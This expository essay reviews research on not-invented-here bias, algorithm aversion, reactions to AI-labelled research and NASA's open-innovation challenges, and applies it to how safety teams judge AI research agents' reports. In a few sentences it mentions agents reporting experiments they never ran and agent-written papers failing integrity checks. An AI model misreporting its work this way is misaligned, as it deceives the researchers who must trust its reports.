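In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) compared reactions to good ideas from a rival in the same company and from a rival at a competitor. According to an article of the same title from Chicago Booth, where Menon worked, MBA students wrote about their experiences of rivalry and responded to scenarios. They rated how they felt about the rival, how much time and money they would spend learning about the rival's idea, and how likely they were to use it.

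The more threatened participants felt by an internal rival, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge, whereas feeling more threatened by an external rival was associated with more interest in the rival's knowledge. Participants also expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's idea than an external rival's, and valued the internal rival's idea less as a result. In *Management Insights* (2006), Menon, Thompson and Choi warn that companies may therefore pay outsiders for knowledge they already have in-house.

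In the last study, some participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. This made them more open to internal rivals' ideas but less motivated to seek outside ideas. Affirming people's worth may therefore help a company whose departments ignore each other, but it could worsen the problem in a team that already neglects outside work.

These studies come closer to testing the status explanation than the company cases do. But participants only said what they would do, and spending imaginary money on a rival's idea carries no risk. The link between threat and avoidance is also partly correlational, since people who feel threatened by a colleague may differ in other ways from those who do not. And the studies were about rivals, so they do not show that people undervalue ideas from colleagues they cooperate with.

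Later experiments suggest that people do not always mark down the idea of a colleague who outdoes them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How different types of envy affect workplace ideas* (2026) describes three online experiments in which participants rated product ideas, such as a refrigerator with rotating shelves. Participants who imagined that the idea came from a colleague at their company who deserved to have it chosen gave it about the same creativity rating as participants who read no story about a colleague. Those who read that the colleague did not deserve it gave lower ratings. In the third experiment, this gap was smaller among participants who read that they fitted in well at the company and shared their coworkers' vision for it.

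The experimenters attribute the lower ratings to malicious envy, the wish to pull a rival down. But they also told these participants that the colleague lacked what it takes to be a great product developer, so the lower ratings may partly reflect reasonable doubts about the colleague's ideas.

### Feeling that an idea is one's own

People's reactions to a suggestion also depend on what it would do to an idea they regard as theirs. In two experiments, *Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012) found that people who felt they owned an idea welcomed suggestions that added to it but resisted suggestions that cut it down. Claiming ownership can also put off the people offering help. The British Psychological Society reports that Brown and Baer asked 230 students in Singapore to comment on a plan to promote a restaurant. Students gave less creative comments if the covering letter asked for their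 input but said, in effect, that the proposal belonged to the writer and not to them.

These experiments examined which changes people accept or offer, but did not measure how much owners overrate their ideas. They suggest that a team will more readily accept an outside finding that extends its method than one showing that part of the method is useless. This could matter in safety research, where a useful finding may be that a safeguard does not work.

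### Which bias to expect

Menon, Thompson and Choi's results seem to contradict Hussinger and Wastyn, who found that German firms resisted knowledge from competitors in particular. The results may differ because the researchers studied different people's reactions. The executives at Fresh Choice and Xerox were choosing what to acquire, and could expect credit for a good choice. In the German firms, the resistance came from employees who had to work with knowledge the firm had acquired. An engineer might feel humiliated by a purchase that pleased an executive. This would also fit the social identity account, since the engineer has more reason than the executive to compare herself with the competitor's engineers.

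The studies suggest these conditions for each bias:

| Condition | Favors outsiders' ideas | Favors the group's own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Colleagues compete for the same promotions | Colleagues cooperate, and outsiders do similar work |
| Credit | Managers earn status by learning from competitors | Researchers earn status by creating their own results |
| Visible flaws | People see colleagues' drafts but only outsiders' finished work | People can inspect outside work and find its flaws |
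| Role | The person judging the idea chooses what to acquire | The person judging it must use it in place of her own work |

The evidence for the effect of rivalry is strongest, because it includes experiments. The effect of who judges the idea is an inference from studies that differed in many other ways, and none of them compared how executives and engineers judged the same idea. Several conditions can also apply at once. For example, a researcher may admire a competitor's result, resent having to replace her own method with it, and still prefer it to a similar result from a colleague.

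### AI agents as rivals

An AI research agent does not compete for promotion, so using its finding does not help a rival's career. If the status explanation is right, researchers should find this easier than using a colleague's finding. But someone has to run the agent, and if that person gets the credit, other researchers may treat the finding as a rival's. These are predictions, as are the claims below that do not name a study.

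An agent could also threaten a researcher's job or her sense of being good at it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 American workers imagine that a colleague or ChatGPT helped them prepare a client presentation, either at their request or unasked. Requested help threatened their self-image more when it came from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. In a second experiment, with 571 people, unrequested AI help was again more threatening, whether the AI offered help first or went ahead without asking.

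The participants responded to imagined situations, and few are likely to have been researchers. If the result applies to safety researchers, they would be more receptive to an agent's report on a question they had asked than to an unprompted one. If researchers react to agents as Menon, Thompson and Choi's participants did to human rivals, they might avoid a threatening result from their own laboratory's agent but closely study a similar one from a competitor's agent.

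Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the questions in the scientists' own recent preprints. Among the 6,749 who responded, highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they did not rate their quality any lower. This may be because people with more status feel they have more to lose. But every idea came from an AI system, so highly cited scientists might be equally reluctant to adopt other people's ideas, perhaps because they have plenty of their own.

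Bao and colleagues also found that scientists preferred AI-generated ideas that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. A safety team with the same preference could pass over an agent's most original findings even if it had time to read them all.

Even a finding that threatens nobody may go unused if nobody feels responsible for it. At Xerox, some PARC technologies met no opposition but still lacked supporters because other groups had their own targets to meet. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people felt less ownership of ideas they had developed with a language model, and warns that they may then lack the motivation to put those ideas into practice. But weaker ownership might also make a failing idea easier to drop.

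Managers and researchers are likely to disagree about an agent's work because researchers examine it more closely. A manager who reads a polished summary sees the work much as Xerox's managers saw Impresse, while a researcher who reads the logs also sees the failed runs and unsupported numbers. The manager may then attribute the researcher's lower opinion to not-invented-here bias or fear for her job, when she has seen more of the evidence. Before drawing that conclusion, the manager should read the logs too, or have someone with no stake in the finding read them.

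## Experiments on trust in algorithms' judgment

A researcher who finds failed runs in an AI agent's logs has reason to trust the agent less, but she may lower her trust too far. It is hard to tell whether she has, because nobody may know for years whether a research finding was right. Psychologists avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, such as how a past student did on an exam. They have found two tendencies that seem to conflict. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. Most of the algorithms in these experiments were statistical formulas that produce a single number, so they could contribute and conceal much less than an AI system that does research.

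### Choosing a forecaster and revising an estimate

In some experiments, participants choose whether their bonus for accuracy will depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. If the algorithm is more accurate, choosing the person is a mistake. But the choice does not show how much participants trusted either one.

Other experiments measure trust by degree. Participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the advice that they moved:

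weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight cannot be calculated if the advice matches her first guess, although the agreement may well have made her more confident.

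When the adviser is a randomly chosen person, the best weight to give the advice is generally about 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. When the adviser is better or worse than oneself, a standard result in statistics gives the best weight as s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of one's own errors and a is the typical size of the adviser's. The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated and do not lean in one direction. If a person's errors are usually twice as large as the adviser's, the best weight is 0.8, and if they are half as large, it is 0.2. A weight of 0.3 is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second.

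### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five choice experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done, and in the other two they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. People's average errors were larger than those of a statistical model that used the same information, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the states.

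Four of the experiments varied what participants saw before choosing. Some saw how the model did on 10 or 15 practice forecasts, some saw how a person did, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, but seeing a person's results did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both had watched the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even those who had watched the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results.

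Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17 exactly right. The model actually got about 6 right, and participants got about 2. Participants who had seen both sets of results expected 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, which was about half as many in each case but still too many.

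Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The rest made the mistake of betting on the forecaster they considered less likely to be exactly right. If a laboratory publishes an agent's error rate next to its researchers' own, the comparison may therefore not persuade everyone, even if it favors the agent.

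### Letting people adjust the output

A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high school students' results on a mathematics test. They learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model over their own judgment when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

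A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could change them by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% of those limited to 2. People who could adjust the forecasts often made them worse, but they still did better overall than people who could not, because more of them used the model.

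In a third experiment, participants made one round of forecasts, saw how they had done and then chose a method for the next round. Average errors were 17.9 percentiles for those who chose to make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts, 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Because participants chose their own method, some of the difference may come from differences between the people in each group. But most participants continued to use the model in some form after seeing its errors, which suggests that the benefit can last.

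Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept forecasts they could adjust, whether the forecasts came from an algorithm or another participant. The chance to make adjustments raised the share who accepted from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's forecasts and from 21% to 41% for the other participant's. The gains were similar, so people seem to want some say over any source they rely on. This fits Baer and Brown's finding that people welcome additions to their own ideas more than cuts.

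A safety team might likewise be more willing to use an agent's method if it could choose some of the settings. Changing a forecast by two percentiles can do little harm, but a small change to a training method might stop it from working, so the team would have to repeat the held-out tests on its own version. And if the agent finds that a safeguard fails, the team has nothing to adjust.

### Lay people who gave algorithms more weight

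Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice instead of asking people to choose. Within each experiment everyone received the same advice on a given question, and only its stated source differed:

| Task | Weight if from an algorithm | Weight if from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
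| Guessing weight again, with advice from one person | 0.50 | 0.35 |

These participants had not seen how accurate the source was. In the photograph task, trusting the algorithm more made them more accurate because its advice was only a pound off, but they would have followed bad advice just as readily. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

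People can show algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion at the same time. In a further experiment with 671 participants, some received advice from one randomly chosen person, while others received advice from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, but the best weights were about 0.5 for one person and almost 1 for an average of 314. They trusted the algorithm more than the person, yet underused its advice by a wider margin than they underused the person's. Researchers could likewise underuse an AI agent even if a survey showed that they trust it more than a colleague.

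Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, less than the 30% typical of earlier studies. The two groups' forecasts were similarly accurate when the advice came from people, but the online participants' were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had mostly ignored it.

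This warning about expertise rests on only three forecasts. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at only 12%, but the event happened, so people who ignored the advice did better. The professionals also discounted human advice, so their behavior looks more like a general reluctance to take outside advice than a dislike of algorithms. A safety team with the same habit would neglect advice from both human outsiders and AI agents, and a campaign to build trust in AI would not address the cause.

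### Why aversion and appreciation both occur

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make errors explains much of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Their own participants had not seen any results either. People might therefore trust an AI agent more than it deserves at first, then lose too much of that trust after they first see it fail.

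People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the difference came from people trusting their own estimates more than another participant's. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore ordinary overconfidence. Alignment researchers will often compare an agent's finding with their own view, the comparison in which people chose the algorithm less often.

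Reactions also depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and do not think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. Co-author Jackson Lu sets out this rule in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, for example. For each study, coders rated how capable AI would seem and how much the task called for personalization. These ratings may differ from what the participants thought.

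A safety team could apply the same test to an agent's finding. If its members believe their training system is unusual, they may feel they need a result made for it, much as a patient wants advice about her own case. They could be right, since one method from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did not carry over to production. The rule predicts which source people will prefer, but not whether they are right about what that source can do.

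Consumers are slightly averse to AI on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favorable than responses to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging AI would respond more favorably than a random person judging the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues add that the aversion varies with context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. An average over two decades of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to current AI systems.

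Another meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, uses data from more than 119,000 people and distinguishes AI that people use as a tool from AI that acts partly on its own. The forecasting models in the experiments above were tools. A research agent also decides what to test and how, so people have to trust those choices as well as its final answer.

### Radiologists who moved toward the AI but did no better

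Experts can take an AI system's advice into account and still gain nothing from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both. The AI system used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

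By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its estimates moved the participants' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history did reduce their errors, by 4%.

The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Giving good advice too little weight would reduce the benefit but should not make anyone worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates underuse from misuse:

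log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she does not. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate should multiply those odds. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on their own) would both equal 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight compared with their own.

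For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% chance of being present, so her odds are 1, and the AI's evidence should multiply them by 10. Her probability should rise to 91%, but with b at 0.26 she multiplies the odds by only about 1.8 and ends up at 65%. Only 16% of participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not seem to explain the gap.

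Radiologists misused the AI's estimate by treating it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect a rare condition, and the AI puts its probability at 30%. On its own, 30% is high for a rare condition, so she becomes more confident. But the AI was probably responding to the same shadow, and 30% may be low for an X-ray with such a shadow. In that case, she should have become less confident. In the experiment, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

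Encouraging the radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the underuse, and might make the double counting worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Both mistakes are average tendencies, however, and 48% of participants improved with the AI's help.

Safety researchers could easily make the same mistake when an agent and a team test a safeguard on the same data and both conclude that it works. The agent's result adds less than it seems to, because a flaw in the data would mislead both. A result from different data or a different method would be better confirmation.

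### From estimates to research findings

A laboratory could measure the weight of advice for research findings by asking researchers, before and after they read an agent's report, how likely the result is to pass a held-out test. Suppose the agent states a probability of 80% and a researcher moves from 20% to 35%. She has moved 15 of the 60 percentage points between her first estimate and the agent's, so the weight is 0.25. If about 80% of the results to which the agent gave that probability have passed, she is probably giving its advice too little weight. If only a third have passed, 35% is about right.

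Even if a researcher correctly estimates the probability that a method works, that doesn't settle whether she should use it. Revising an estimate takes no effort, but adopting a method may take weeks of engineering. She could sensibly ignore a method she is 90% sure works because the gain is small, or try one she is only 30% sure of because it is easy to test. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people believe an algorithm than of whether they will act on what it produces.

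Errors in research also differ from errors in forecasting. A forecast that misses by a few percentiles reveals little about the next one, but an agent that reports an experiment it never ran gives people reason to doubt its other reports. A sharp loss of trust after discovering the false report could be justified, even though the participants who abandoned a better forecasting model were making a mistake.

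A forecast is only a number, whereas an agent's report contains arguments, code and data. A careful reader can use these to decide how far to trust the result, but a fluent argument could also persuade her of a wrong one. The experiments with language models by Harari and Amir and by Bao and colleagues measured people's willingness to accept help or ideas, but did not test whether people relied on the models more than the models' accuracy justified.

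Seeing a model's forecast first may lead people to over-rely on it. In the mathematics test experiment, participants who saw the model's forecast first and could change it freely ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for those who forecast without seeing it. Staying close to the model's forecast helped them because the model was the better forecaster, but people could stay just as close to a flawed report. A researcher could guard against this by writing down what she expects an experiment to show before she reads the agent's result. Her prediction would also provide the first estimate needed to calculate how much weight she gave that result.

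## Experiments on research labelled as AI-produced

A researcher who reads an agent's report usually knows that an AI system produced it. Experimenters can measure the effect of this knowledge by keeping a text the same and changing only what they tell readers about its source. Most such experiments on research have used abstracts, so they measure reactions to writing more than trust in findings.

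### Readers who knew the source and readers who guessed

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 readers with expertise in the field. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one that a small language model had written from the rest of the paper, and the original as edited by the same model. Some readers knew which version they were reading, while the others had to guess. Those guesses were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would produce with three options.

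Both groups rated the abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2. The estimated averages for trust were:

| Version | Readers who guessed the source | Readers who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increases trust, even in AI-written abstracts, but trust in those abstracts hardly changed. They were the most trusted version among readers who guessed the source and the least trusted among readers who knew it. That would fit the label having reduced trust in them relative to the other versions. The reversal could also be chance, since each group had only about 35 readers and the published tests compare each average with a neutral rating, not with the other group's average.

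Readers then saw all three versions and chose one. Of those who knew the sources, 55% chose the AI-edited abstract, so they did not object to AI involvement as such. Those who had to guess the sources had no clear preference. Readers in both groups tended to reject the version they had studied first, choosing it 22% of the time instead of the 33% expected by chance. This fits Menon and Pfeffer's idea that people think less of work they have examined closely.

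### Abstracts edited for submission

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how people edited a text instead of what they thought of it. They gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to prepare for an imaginary conference, with a possible $15 bonus for acceptance. Some edited the original abstracts of published papers, and others versions generated by the language model GPT-4o. Half of each group knew the source. A separate pool of 159 reviewers, who never learned the source, compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on it.

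| Abstract | Average edits (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| By people, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| By people, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| By AI, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| By AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors changed AI-written abstracts slightly less on average when they knew the source, though that difference could easily be chance. If they had distrusted AI writing, they should have changed it more. Disclosure more clearly reduced changes to the human-written abstracts, perhaps because editors felt less entitled to rewrite a colleague's work. When the source was hidden, editors with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones, while less qualified editors did the opposite.

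Lightly edited AI-written abstracts and the other abstracts did not differ significantly in acceptance rate. But all the abstracts described research that had already passed peer review, so the editors had no reason to doubt the findings, whereas they might doubt an agent's report.

### Swapped labels

Neither experiment put a false label on a text, so neither could compare reactions to the same text under both labels. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, did this with ordinary writing. They asked online workers to choose between a human-written text and an AI-written one that did the same job. The workers saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels:

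| Share choosing the human-written text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia entries | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive essays | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Correct labels raised the human-written text's share by about 15 or 16 percentage points. (Zhu and colleagues report a preference of "over 30%", which is the relative increase.) With swapped labels, most workers chose the AI-written text because they thought a person had written it. The labels therefore influenced them more than the writing did. However, the workers had to choose between two texts they found about equally good, and even a slight prejudice can decide such a choice. The results do not show that they would reject a clearly better text because of its label.

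Something similar may happen with academic writing. Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators favored texts labelled as human-written even when the label was wrong.

An AI label can also make people more careful. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged online comments that contained logical fallacies. More participants fell for the fallacies when the label named a human writer, with or without AI assistance. A safety team that reads AI-labelled reports more skeptically might catch more errors, but it should then read its colleagues' reports just as skeptically.

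There is less evidence on whole papers, hypotheses and proofs. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) know of no study that tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They cite an analysis of real peer review in which weak papers got lower ratings if they contained text that a detector attributed to AI, but strong papers did not. That could reflect prejudice, but the weak papers with AI-written text may have had other faults. Bao and colleagues' survey cannot fill this gap, because every hypothesis in it came from an AI system.

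### Research ideas judged blind, then carried out

Under source blinding, the people judging a finding do not know who or what produced it, so the label cannot influence them. Experts may then rate AI-generated work highly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each. An AI system generated ideas on the same seven topics, one of which was safety. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small test, experts could then identify the AI-generated ones only half the time. The 79 reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

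The higher ratings did not last. In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. New reviewers then judged the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
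|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be chance.

The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and rated the idea accordingly. The later reviewers could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI-generated idea had impressed a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the substitution. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation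 in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

Labels and good-looking proposals can both mislead people. A reviewer who had marked down the AI ideas because of their source would have come closer to the final scores than the blinded reviewers did, but without having found anything wrong with the ideas. Polished style can also mislead. One of Akpinar and colleagues' guessers thought that an AI-written abstract must be the work of "a well educated researcher". Source blinding is therefore most useful when reviewers also have results they can check.

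These scores are probably weak evidence about current AI systems. The ideas came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all concerned prompting language models. Only six of the 43 were about safety. An AI research agent also runs its own experiments, so readers of its report have to speculate less about whether the method works, but they have to check that the agent really ran the experiments it describes.

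### AI systems as reviewers

A laboratory with more agent reports than its staff can read might have another AI system sort them, but AI systems can respond to labels too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping the labels on literary passages shifted people's choices toward the passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models' choices by 34.3 points.

Leysen and colleagues tested this with research papers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a major machine learning conference, and replaced only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the altered papers from 0 to 10. The table gives the lowest and highest average change across reviewers, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI:

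| Stated use of AI | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Polishing the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Writing code | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helping with design, analysis and interpretation | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planning and running the experiments as an agent | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Doing all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 |

No reviewer significantly penalized the first three uses, although two of the six did not see the statements about code and research help. Three reviewers significantly penalized the statement about an agent, even though it said the authors had reviewed each step. All six penalized papers that AI had supposedly produced alone.

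Penalties of less than half a point can still get papers rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers according to a single AI reviewer, where only one of the accepted papers discloses an agent's work. The reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers when the disclosure was added than when they reviewed the papers a second time without it. The effect might be weaker at real conferences, which use several reviewers.

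It is unclear what the AI reviewers were reacting to, because each level of AI use had only one wording. Of the statements that disclosed AI use, only the one saying AI did everything did not say the authors took responsibility for the content. The penalty might also be partly reasonable, since readers often cannot tell from a paper alone whether its experiments took place, and most of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* failed an integrity check. Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the papers were otherwise identical and the reviewers checked no code or data. Whether a penalty of this size is justified depends on how often agent-written papers turn out to be wrong.

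Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statements but consider not showing them to AI reviewers. A laboratory could do the same when it sorts agents' reports. Even then, it should not rely on the AI reviewer's opinion of which ideas are promising. Bao and colleagues compared three AI judges' ratings of hypotheses with scientists' ratings of the same hypotheses, and no judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure.

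### Rules about AI-written research

Formal rules can keep AI-generated work from readers before anyone has judged it. According to Akpinar and colleagues, conferences including AAAI and AIES prohibit text generated wholesale by AI, while CHI, CSCW and NeurIPS explicitly allow AI for editing. ICLR requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a statement of AI use. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these papers and found 24 that reported largely independent research by AI, such as running experiments, and none that reported using no AI.

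One reason for such rules is accountability. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that leading journals do not accept AI systems as authors because these systems cannot take responsibility for the work. Their own concern is the volume of survey papers. They found more than 10,000 in computer science posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2020 to 2024, with growth speeding up around the release of ChatGPT. In one case, more than five surveys of the same new technical standard appeared in about a month. They argue that such papers are often redundant or inaccurate and take up reviewers' time, and they call for disclosure and expert oversight. They estimated how many were AI-written using an automatic detector, which can be wrong, but too many redundant surveys would be a problem whoever wrote them.

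Other rules depend on whether people can check the work. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, considers computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems only if referees check the human part in the usual way and an interested person can readily confirm that the code does what its authors claim. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that this rule does not depend on who wrote the proof. A safety team could similarly accept agents' reports only if they come with code and logs that someone can check.

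Many scientists care about the source of research, at least when asked in general terms. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,944 responses to a survey that the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* conducted among its authors in May and June 2025. The astronomers strongly supported using AI to edit language, but few supported using it to generate scientific content. Junior researchers were only modestly more open to AI in the editorial process. About 10% of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The astronomers also did not judge any actual findings, and they might accept an AI-generated result if they could confirm it with their own data.

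Researchers who expect a penalty for disclosing AI use have a reason to hide it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of proofs found with AI, warns that they may instead avoid using AI on their most promising ideas. It proposes judging a theorem and its proof on their merits while still requiring authors to describe the process. Nondisclosure already seems common. Leysen and colleagues cite a study of journals in early 2025 in which about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

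Hidden AI use would be a particular problem in safety research, because a team checking for shared errors needs to know which results came from the same model. A laboratory could record the source of every finding but reveal it to reviewers only after they have written down a first rating. The reviewers could then change that rating if the source gave them a specific reason to, and the laboratory would have a record of how much their ratings changed after they saw the label.

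## NASA researchers and open innovation challenges

Researchers at NASA's Space Life Sciences Directorate had more at stake than people in the labelling experiments, who had little to lose by approving a text. In 2009, the directorate invited the public to solve problems its researchers were working on themselves. Lifshitz-Assaf followed the researchers for three years for *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (2018). Some used the outsiders' solutions, but others left them untested, including some who had publicly praised the approach.

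### Fourteen problems for outsiders

The directorate, based at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, works on keeping astronauts healthy. In 2005 it lost 45% of its research budget, but its mission stayed the same. *Open Innovation at NASA*, by its director Jeffrey Davis with Richard and Keeton, explains why it looked for outside help. Managers consulted twenty other organizations, all of which said they could not innovate effectively without partners. The managers also attended Harvard workshops on open innovation, which in this case meant posting technical problems online for anyone to solve. Their strategy explicitly aimed to challenge the "not invented here" syndrome.

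The directorate posted 14 problems on three platforms in 2009 and 2010. Seven went to InnoCentive, which offers prizes to several hundred thousand registered solvers, and six went to yet2.com, which searches for organizations that may already have a suitable technology. The other went to TopCoder, which runs programming contests. Davis and Richard (2011) report in *Advancing Innovation Through Collaboration* that the directorate also put 20 other problems to staff across NASA.

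More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on the 14 public problems. NASA's researchers judged three of the problems fully solved and six partly solved. About 100 NASA professionals worked on the same problems in the usual way over the same period and made no major advance. However, NASA's projects normally took three to five years, so such a short comparison favors the faster method.

The best-known problem was to forecast solar particle events, bursts of particles from the sun that expose astronauts to radiation. Existing methods gave one or two hours' warning, but NASA wanted 4 to 24 hours with at least 50% accuracy. More than 500 people showed interest and 11 submitted solutions. Bruce Cragin, a retired radio engineer from New Hampshire profiled in NASA's *Success Story*, won the $30,000 prize. He used data from radio equipment on the ground, while specialists relied on satellite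 data. His algorithm forecast events eight hours ahead with 75% accuracy, and it was 80–85% accurate in NASA's first tests.

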